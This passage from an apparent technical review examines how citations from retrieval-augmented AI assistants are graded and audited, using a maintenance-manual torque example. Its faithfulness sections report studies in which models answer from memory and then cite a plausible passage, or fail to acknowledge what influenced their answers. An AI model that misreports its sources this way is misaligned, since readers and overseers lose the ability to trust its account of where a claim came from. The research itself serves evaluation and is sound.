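| Full support | The mounting bolts take 60 N·m. | Torque table | The row for this pump gives 60 N·m. |
| Partial support | The mounting bolts take 60 N·m and need checking after a day. | Torque table | The table gives the torque but has nothing on checking. |
| On topic, no support | The mounting bolts take 60 N·m. | Removal procedure | The procedure mentions the bolts but gives no torque. |
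| Contradiction | The mounting bolts take 45 N·m. | Torque table | The row for this pump gives 60 N·m. |

Many studies use only three grades. Liu and colleagues' "no support" covers both irrelevant and contradictory pages. The grading instructions in *InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes surveys of scientific papers, also count contradictions as unsupported. Its reported support rate combines full and partial support. For a manual, contradictions should be counted separately. An irrelevant citation, such as one to the removal procedure, wastes the mechanic's time, but a contradiction means the answer is wrong and the right value is on the cited page.

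### Wrong rows, calculated values and missing warnings

The error in the last row of the table, 45 N·m, is easy to miss because the cited passage contains that number and the words "mounting bolts". A judge who sees only the answer sentence and the torque table might also accept it, since 45 N·m is right for some pumps. The judge can tell only from the question that the claim is about pump 1620, and therefore needs the question, the answer and the whole torque table with its headings. This check cannot replace the revision filter, because the superseded 50 N·m would still pass.

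With lubricated threads, the right answer is 48 N·m. Although this number appears nowhere in the manual, the torque table and the lubrication note together support it, because getting from 60 to 48 takes only arithmetic. If the mechanic had used a thread sealant and the answer treated it as a lubricant, the passages would not support the result, because neither establishes that a sealant can be treated as a lubricant, even if an engineer would agree that it can.

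Neither passage alone supports 48 N·m, and the table seems to contradict it. A judge who checks one citation at a time may therefore reject a correct answer. The claim is easier to check if the answer shows the calculation, for example "60 N·m from the table, less 20 percent for lubricated threads, is 48 N·m."

A step quoted without its warning is harder to grade. Suppose the removal procedure begins with "Warning: relieve the pressure before loosening the bolts", followed by "Loosen the four mounting bolts." An answer that repeats only the instruction matches the manual word for word, so most judges would rate it fully supported. If the answer presents loosening the bolts as the first step, the procedure contradicts it. But a judge who checks the answer statement by statement will find none about pressure.

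*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) argues that support checks should also test whether the answer preserves important relationships in the source. Its software does this for structured records, but the method still needs testing against human judgments. A simpler approach for manuals would be to list the warnings that apply to each cited step and look for them in the answer.

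### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise citation quality across a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines both exactly for ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically.

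Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites. The function φ(text, s) equals 1 if the text establishes the statement and 0 if it does not. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A cited passage c is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if it is not irrelevant and its statement has a recall of 1, and a precision of 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average recall of its statements, and its precision is the average precision of its citations.

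Here is an invented answer about pump 1620, with four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lubricated threads, the mounting bolts take 48 N·m. | Torque table, lubrication note | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| With dry threads, the cover bolts take 20 N·m. | Torque table, general description | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Fit new washers before tightening the bolts. | Removal procedure | 0 | 0 of 1 |
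| Check the torque again after a day. | None | 0 | None |

The statement about 48 N·m needs both its citations, so both count toward precision. The table alone supports the 20 N·m figure, and the general description gives no torques, so the citation to the general description is irrelevant. The removal procedure doesn't mention new washers, so it doesn't support the statement about them. Two of the four statements are supported, which gives a recall of 0.5, and three of the five citations count, which gives a precision of 0.6.

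ALCE does not penalise all redundancy. If the second citation for the cover bolts had been another page that gives 20 N·m, both citations would count. But the rule handles duplicates badly when a statement needs several passages. Suppose the system supports 48 N·m by citing the torque table, the lubrication note, and a sentence that the parser generated from the table's row. Neither the table nor the sentence supports 48 N·m alone, and removing either one would leave the claim supported because the other would remain. ALCE therefore marks both as irrelevant and counts only the note, for a precision of 1/3.

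Liu and colleagues' version avoids this. When the citations support the statement together but none does so alone, it counts each citation that partly supports the statement, so the precision would be 3/3. A team whose index contains both tables and sentences made from their rows should use this version or merge the duplicates before scoring.

An answer can have high citation scores without being useful. Gao and colleagues note that a system could copy the top search result, cite it, and get almost perfect citation scores. Citations for trivial facts can also raise the average. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer had five citations for the word "novel" and the book's title but none for "three months". A test on manuals should therefore report a separate score for statements that contain a value, a condition or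 an instruction.

### Who judges support

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so most studies use software. An entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, can directly replace φ. ALCE uses one with 11 billion parameters. When Gao and colleagues compared it with human labels, its accuracy was 85.1 percent on recall and 77.6 percent on precision. Precision was lower partly because the model cannot detect partial support.

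Two judges who both accept most citations will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the judges agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The entailment model's kappa with human judges was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

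Optimising a system against an automatic judge can inflate the score that judge gives it. On one question set, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3 percent according to the entailment model and 74.7 percent according to people. The researchers then had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the entailment model scored highest. The entailment model's score rose to 83.9 percent, but the human score rose only to 79.3 percent.

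Language models can also judge support if a prompt gives them the claim, the passage and the grades. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human judges trained for the task. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, runs shared tests of search systems. GPT-4o and the judges each graded 6,742 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages as full, partial or no support, and they agreed on 56 percent. Chance agreement would be about 34 percent, given how often each side used each grade, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

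GPT-4o graded more leniently than the human judges, finding no support in 18 percent of pairs compared with their 35 percent. On another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of that increase may have come from judges deferring to the model.

The human grades were not always right either. An independent grader reviewed 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the human judges had disagreed. When the judges had not seen GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, the independent grader agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original judge 31 percent. The human judges sometimes missed a fact in the middle of a passage or relied on their own knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the answer sentence, where a condition such as "if the threads are lubricated" often appears.

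Judging the 48 N·m claim this way would also be unfair, because the TREC judges saw only the first passage cited for each sentence. System rankings were more reliable than individual grades. GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested newer judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. To make the test hard, they altered about 60 percent of the claims in a long report. For example, one altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a relevant textbook page that describes it as infinite. Only 18.4 percent of the pairs had factual support.

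The eight judges included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. Their kappas for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and their F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. The differences in F1 could be due to chance, so a cheap judge may be good enough. Two judges had also helped produce the reference labels, which may have slightly raised their scores, although a person reviewed every label.

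Human agreement limits what any automatic judge can achieve. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had two people classify the citation errors in 50 sentences, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The paper's automatic method agreed with the final human labels with a kappa of 0.62. Such judges are useful for comparing two versions of a system, but are too unreliable to approve a torque value on their own.

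Experts can judge answers about equipment better, but their time is scarce. In the evaluation of *SuSi-RAG* (2026), a question-answering system for equipment maintenance, a specialist graded answers from 0 to 3 against reference answers. The grades cover only 23 of the 26 questions, partly because the researchers added two questions later and could not bring back the same experts. Specialists can also fill gaps in a cited passage from memory, as some of the TREC judges did, so they should grade whether an answer is correct separately from whether the passage supports it.

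### Numbers, units and tables

*NumPert* (2025) tested models that check public claims against evidence and found all of them highly vulnerable to altered numbers, particularly when the researchers masked a number or made it negative. Training models on altered claims may partly fix this weakness, as *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that it substantially reduces their errors. Both studies used public fact-checking data, but tests of such models on units or rows in technical tables are hard to find.

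When units differ, a wrong claim can look better supported than a correct one. The torque for the lubricated bolts is 48 N·m, or about 35 lb·ft, so a judge should accept "35 lb·ft". It should reject "48 lb·ft", which repeats the expected number but equals about 65 N·m, more than a third too high.

When the cited passage is a table, a judge that reads the same extracted text as the model will repeat the parser's mistakes. The judge should therefore be given an image of the printed table, or at least a separate extraction.

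Ordinary code is better suited than a language model to checking values. A program can extract the number, unit and conditions from a claim, convert the unit, find the right row in the cited table and repeat the calculation. A language model can then judge the remaining text. To test the combined checker, a team can take correct, well-cited answers and introduce one error into each, such as copying a value from the neighbouring row, changing a unit or deleting a condition. The share of altered answers that the checker accepts shows how often it misses such errors.

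### How often citations hold up on the web

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues ran the first large audit of commercial systems. They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat and had people judge the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentence. These products have since changed or closed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

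Later audits still find many failures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested public products including GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Perplexity, You.com, Copilot and Gemini. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent in their "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write long reports. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wu and colleagues that about 30 percent of statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited.

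In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on web research questions. A program collected each claim and its citation, and a language model judged whether the cited page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
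| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most of these models, citations nearly always lead to a working page on the right subject, but the page often does not support the claim, so a quick look at it could mislead a reader. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on a single automatic judge, which failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Liu and colleagues counted only citations within the sentence itself.

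More searching made citations less likely to support their claims. As the limit on tool calls, which include searches, rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. The starting figures may rest on few citations, since GPT-5.4's exact score of 78.6 percent matches 11 out of 14. A manual assistant that searches once and reads five passages is closer to the low end of this range, so its citations may support its claims more often than those in long web reports.

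How partial support is counted can change the result more than the choice of model. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real biomedical publications by DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1. The cited papers fully supported 37.4 percent of the claims and partly supported 46.7 percent, so 84 percent of the citations are correct if partial support counts and 37 percent if it does not. Two judges also differed on how often the cited paper did not support the claim at all, at 15.9 and 10.6 percent.

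Some benchmarks give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another, drawn from real Perplexity requests, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

These audits do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. For the models tested, the figures show only that unsupported citations were common. The figures cannot be combined into a single error rate because one audit counts sentences, another counts citations, and they use different rules for partial support.

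Hirsch and colleagues traced where the errors arise in three open-source research systems, in which one component searches, another writes notes and a third assembles the report. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62 percent. Many of the errors were in the citations rather than the facts. For example, some statements lacked a source even though the component's input supported them.

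Telling AI-Q's main component not to use uncited information, and giving it the original snippets instead of rewritten notes, raised citation recall by 5 percentage points. A system for manuals can likewise give the model the original passages, each labelled with its page and revision, rather than summaries.

### Evidence from technical documents

In *Optimizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Electrical Engineering*, Alawadhi and Abbas (2025) compared three language models, each with three chunking methods, on 12 documents about a series of ABB circuit breakers, totaling about 538,000 tokens. They wrote 31 test questions with reference answers.

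The study scored the answers with RAGAS, a RAG evaluation package. Its faithfulness measure checks whether the claims in an answer agree with the retrieved text. It measures support but does not show whether the model used the text. Faithfulness scores ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o to 0.86 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with chunks that followed page boundaries. The retrieved passages scored at least 0.94 for relevance with every combination, so this study also found a gap between relevance and support.

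RAGAS compares an answer with all the retrieved text, so a claim passes if any retrieved chunk supports it, even if the answer cites a different chunk or none. These scores therefore don't measure citation correctness. With only 31 questions, the differences between models and chunking methods are also uncertain.

Some answers contained errors that matter in a manual. One question was how to activate the terminating resistor on a communication module. The reference answer is 120 Ω, with switches 1 and 2 set to ON. Of the nine combinations, four gave 120 Ω, two gave no value and three gave a wrong one. None gave the switch positions. All three wrong answers came from the chunking method that ignored section boundaries. GPT-4o and Claude answered 390 Ω, and Cohere's model described a 220 Ω resistor on a different module.

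The wrong values probably came from the documents. According to one of the correct answers, the network may need additional resistors of 220 and 390 Ω. A judge that checked only whether the number appeared in the retrieved text could therefore have accepted all three wrong answers.

Another question asked for the breaker's ground-fault pickup settings, meaning the current to earth at which it trips. The reference answer gives a range of 0.1 to 1 times the rated current. Two answers gave 50,000 amperes. A third gave the same figure, with the same tolerance, as the interrupting rating, the largest current the breaker can safely interrupt, so the two wrong answers had probably taken a real value from the wrong field. One of them also listed rated currents of up to 1,200 amperes, so its pickup setting was more than forty times too high. Alawadhi and Abbas describe most of the answers to this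 question as unhelpful rather than incorrect, which seems too generous to these two.

They conclude that being right about 80 percent of the time is not good enough for engineering. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may avoid some of these errors.

In *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026) describe a system they built for more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and reports of lessons learned from missions. They compared Llama and OpenAI models using automatic measures and user studies, and found the approach effective for both technical and non-technical users. This suggests that people can use such a system on a large technical collection, but users may find an answer helpful without checking that its citations support it.

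No recent audit appears to have measured how often citations to maintenance manuals support the claims they accompany. Ha and colleagues scored the Cessna answers by similarity to reference answers, and *SuSi-RAG* scored its answers for correctness, completeness and similarity. *STELLA* (2026), which builds a search benchmark from NASA reports, notes that aerospace has no established way to test which document and evidence a system used for an answer.

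The web audits are a poor substitute for measuring how well an assistant for technical manuals supports its own answers. Such an assistant has the advantage of searching a fixed collection and citing short passages, but its answers depend more on tables, units and conditions, which automatic judges handle badly. A company can measure the support rate by having technicians grade a random sample of statements from real answers. If the cited passages fully support 160 of 200 statements, the estimate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The technicians should record contradictions and missing warnings separately, because a single contradicted torque value may matter more than a dozen missing citations.

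## Faithfulness: whether the model used the passage it cites

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited passage, and that passage both supports the statement and causally influenced it. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, whether or not it influenced it. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model post-rationalizes, meaning it produces a statement from parametric memory and then attaches a plausible passage to it.

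Suppose the model's training data included the superseded pump manual, which gave 50 N·m for the mounting bolts and 20 N·m for the cover bolts. For pump 1620 with dry threads, the current table gives 60 N·m for the mounting bolts and still gives 20 N·m for the cover bolts. The model cites the current table each time.

| Answer | Where the number came from | Correct citation? | Faithful citation? |
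|---|---|---|---|
| Cover bolts: 20 N·m | Current table | Yes | Yes |
| Cover bolts: 20 N·m | Memory of the old revision | Yes | No |
| Mounting bolts: 50 N·m | Memory of the old revision | No | No |

A good support check would flag the 50 N·m value, because the cited table contradicts it. But no support check can distinguish between the two answers about the cover bolts, because they look identical. The value the model remembered is right only because that torque did not change between revisions.

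Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or reach it in another way, such as from a different passage. If someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

### Citing before, with or after the answer

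Some systems choose passages first and then write each sentence from them, so the citation isn't added afterwards, although the model may still fill in a value from memory. Other systems write the citation markers along with the answer, so the model at least had the passage in its prompt when it made the claim.

A third group writes an answer without citations and then looks for passages that fit. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations unfaithful by design, because they come from a separate search and do not reflect how the model reached its answer. One exception is the group of methods described in *C²-Cite* (2026), which use the model's internal signals to trace a finished answer back to its sources but require extra computation. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58 percent of methods that draw on external documents retrieve them before generating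 the answer and 18 percent do so afterwards.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterwards, mostly using the same small Llama model. On the ALCE benchmark, the more elaborate method of adding citations afterwards included 75 percent of the reference citations, compared with 37 percent for its counterpart that cited during writing. Across all the tests, human judges found that every claim was properly supported in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of answers with citations written alongside the text. The researchers recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

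However, none of their measures covers whether the source influenced the claim. In one test, the methods that cite afterwards received a finished claim and only had to find a source for it, so the source cannot have shaped the claim. A system can therefore score well on correctness even if all its citations are unfaithful.

### The 2024 planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested whether post-rationalization also affects citations that a model writes itself. Their four-step experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations, and real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia.

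1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

A name without any facts around it is not evidence, so a citation to the altered passage counted as a sign that the model was matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. These rates describe one model from 2024, but the method is still in use.

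### What a control changes

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then planted the four consecutive words from the sentence that had the most letters in total.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

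Their main improvement was a control in which the model saw the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The table shows the results for passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited.

| Question set | Citation moved, words planted | Citation moved, no words planted | Effect |
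|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1 points |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8 points |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9 points |

The control is necessarily zero here because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model, which always chose the most likely next token, repeated its original answer. The first three sets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the type of text or the longer answers explained the lower rate on RAGTruth. Neither rate necessarily applies to manuals.

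The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cited for something else. With the words planted, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, which looks like very frequent post-rationalization. Without the words, it cited them 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a negative effect on all four sets. On Natural Questions, the rates were 58 of 69 and 69 of 69, a difference of −16 points.

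Counting only the citation attached to the original claim reversed the result, to between 11 and 20 points. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the particular statement, so this problem probably does not explain their 55 percent.

The two studies' rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and citation rules. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original, while Qwen had to drop one to cite the other. Wallat and colleagues also excluded the 30 to 37 percent of answers in which the original statement did not reappear. If those answers count as cases where the citation did not move, the rate for random passages falls from 12 to 8.6 percent (116 of 1,344), close to the 10.8 percent that Khan and Bhuyan found for random passages on Natural Questions. For relevant but uncited passages,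 the adjusted rate is still more than a third, far above 14 percent.

### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The inference from a moved citation to an unfaithful original needs four premises:

- The planted words, and not chance or some other effect of editing the prompt, moved the citation.
- The altered passage gave the model no good reason to cite it.
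- A model that had taken the claim from the original passage would have kept citing that passage.
- The model reached its answer in the same way both times.

The model's output did not vary between identical runs, so chance is not a problem in this experiment. Chance could affect results in a live system, where models usually choose tokens partly at random. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote answers again from identical records of web searches, and 15 percent of its decisions about whether to cite a particular page changed. A control that added four unrelated words would show whether the wording mattered or whether any addition could have moved the citation.

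The model may have had a reason to cite the altered passage, because the planted words partly state the claim. At the end of a passage about the Joker, "Heath Ledger plays the" is close to a complete answer. Similarly, if a researcher planted "mounting bolts take 60" in the pump's removal procedure, the procedure would contain the torque. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, so it may have been following instructions when it cited the altered one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. The objection is weaker when the words go into a passage taken from another question, where the effect was 2 to 11 points.

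The least secure of the four assumptions is that a model would keep citing the passage it used. A model could read 60 N·m in the torque table and then choose its citation by a separate, cruder process, such as looking for shared words. The original citation would meet all three conditions for faithfulness, but a planted phrase could still make the model cite a different passage.

Citations can depend on factors unrelated to evidence, such as formatting. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received about 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, with no clear change in the total number of citations.

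Planting also changes the prompt, so the model may not have produced its second answer in the same way as its first. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes the process was the same and that checking this would require looking inside the model. The planting experiments show that a few matching words can redirect citations, which makes the citations poor evidence of where a claim came from, but they do not show how many of the original claims came from memory.

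### Changing the value in the passage

A more direct test is to alter the fact and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. For the pump's cover bolts, this would mean changing every 20 N·m in the passages to, say, 23 N·m. The model has used the passages if it now answers 23 and has relied on memory if it still answers 20.

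Five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model were each asked 800 questions. Among answers that clearly gave either the number in the passage or the one from the model's memory, the share from memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent for the largest tested, which has about 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7 percent, although it is smaller than that Qwen model.

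The numbers were mostly dates. The 14-billion-parameter model kept the original number in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers moved the dates by two to five years, and in 17.6 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the smaller change gives a better estimate of how often a model ignores its passages.

Passage titles can also distort the result. At first the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original value in a title. Correcting this cut the rate for one Qwen model from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. In a manual, the original value could also remain in a caption or in a generated description of a table.

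The answers from memory rarely looked different from answers based on the passages. The four largest models cited passages for 89 to 100 percent of the former, about as often as for the latter. An entailment model that compared answers with the passages did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

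That explanation fits ordinary use but not this experiment, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value. The entailment model failed to detect a contradiction in the text, much as other automatic judges miss changed numbers. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value the answer gave, so a program that compared numbers would have flagged all of them. In ordinary use, the remembered value often matches the passage, and then even a perfect comparison would find nothing wrong.

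Models relied on memory more often when they knew the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages, 13.2 percent of its answers came from memory, compared with 2.9 percent when it could not. Answers from memory are therefore probably less common for an obscure pump than for a widely copied document such as the Cessna manual. The model still followed the altered passage in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the value.

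This makes it hard to detect answers from memory automatically. The best signals compared the model's confidence in the value with and without the passages. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, they would rank the pair correctly about 79 percent of the time. But they mainly measured whether the model knew the value, not whether it used that knowledge. At every setting, more than half of the flagged answers were false alarms.

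### Evidence from inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference between opening a citation and ending the sentence:

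score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference. A score of 1 means that copying a signal from the relevant run into the irrelevant one fully restores the citation, and a score of 0 means that copying it has no effect.

No single component of the model controlled citing. An important early step detected that the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing runs alongside answering as a partly separate process. If so, a planted phrase could change the citation even when the model had taken the answer from the original passage.

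In a manual, matching names would be a poor way to judge whether a passage supports an answer, because the torque table and the removal procedure both mention the mounting bolts. But the experiment used one small model, one document at a time and simple factual questions. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not confirm that the two processes are separate.

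A model's internal states may still show whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect this from the internal states of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The classifiers reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 and also worked on question sets outside their training data. Abbas and colleagues tested only signals from the models' output probabilities, which may be why those signals did worse. Companies that use a model through a commercial service usually cannot read its internal states, so for now such classifiers are mainly an option for open models.

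### Training models to report what they used

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched a reference. Search-R1 and ReSearch followed planted words about as often as the original model. The third agent, R-Search, did so slightly more often on all four question sets, but only one of the differences, 3 points, was statistically significant.

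The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. All the models received the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches, so the result may not hold when they search for themselves. The result is unsurprising, though, because the rewards did not depend on which passage a model cited.

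A reward can depend on the citation directly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, scored a citation by removing the cited sentences from the prompt and then by keeping only those sentences:

reward = log p(claim | cited text only) − log p(claim | everything except the cited text)

Suppose a model gives the claim about the cover bolts a probability of 0.9 with the torque table alone and 0.1 without it. The reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the model learned the 20 N·m figure in training, the probability without the table might be 0.8, and the reward would fall to about 0.12. The reward would also be low if a second retrieved page gave the same torque, even if the model had used the table.

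Training with this reward, then choosing the best of ten candidate citations for each statement, raised the citation F1 score from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements, so the gain is in correctness, and it isn't clear how much faithfulness improved. Abbas and colleagues used the same two kinds of removal to detect answers the model gave from memory, but this only weakly separated them from answers based on the passages.

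Another approach is to ask the model what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response by naming any information its answer depended on. The researchers then repeated each question four times without the suggestion, and counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats.

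Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 percent, but it also credited 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. The suggestions came from users rather than manuals, so the rates may not carry over to citations. They do show that newer and larger models do not necessarily report their sources accurately.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on their own answers, changing only the final line to match the results of the repeated questions. The accuracy of one model's reports about user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5. For passages that argued for a wrong answer, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. The trained model was still wrong in about one in six cases across several kinds of information, and the researchers recommend rerunning important questions without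 the source as a further check.

### If the passage supports the claim anyway

If the mechanic finds 20 N·m for the cover bolts on pump 1620 in the current torque table, the model's answer of 20 N·m is right, whether it came from the table or from training data. For a reader who checks the source, faithfulness matters less than whether the cited passage supports the answer and applies to the equipment.

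Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters most when documents are too complex to check easily, which could include long maintenance procedures. A model that recalls the steps from an old revision may omit a caution added in the new one, and a reader who compares only a few steps with the cited page could miss the omission. Readers who don't open the source are more exposed, because they have no other way to tell that the answer didn't come from it.

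Faithfulness matters more to the company that maintains the system. If the next revision raises the cover-bolt torque to 25 N·m, a model that reads the table will give the new value, while one that relies on memory may still give the old value of 20 and cite the new page. Testing citation correctness before the revision would not distinguish the two models. The same test could catch the error after the revision, but mechanics might already have used the wrong value.

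A company can test for this in advance by changing values in a separate copy of its index and counting how many answers still give the old ones. The changes should be small and plausible, and they should cover captions and generated table descriptions as well as the main text. If the system searches page images, those need changing too. The test requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models. If none of 100 answers gives the old value, the true rate is probably below about 3 percent for similar questions. The test copy must stay out of the live system because it contains deliberately wrong torque values.

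## Perceived authority: whether citations make unsupported claims more believable

Suppose the assistant gives the mechanic a torque of 72 N·m for the mounting bolts on pump 1620 with dry threads. The correct torque is 60 N·m, and the cited removal procedure contains no torques. The citation does harm if it makes the mechanic more willing to believe or use the wrong value.

Researchers have tested the influence of citations with different measures, which are easy to confuse.

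| Measure | What the participant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Rates an answer | Gives "72 N·m" 8 points out of 10 |
| Preference | Chooses between two answers | Votes for the answer with more citations |
| Reliance | Acts on an answer | Sets the wrench to 72 N·m |

The studies in this section measured trust and preference, mostly among members of the public with general questions, but a wrong answer can damage a pump only if someone relies on it. A mechanic might trust an answer and still look up the torque, or doubt it and use it anyway because the job is late. Ding, Facciani and colleagues note in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) that earlier research found that greater trust in an AI system does not necessarily lead people to rely on it more.

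### Random citations and stated trust

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

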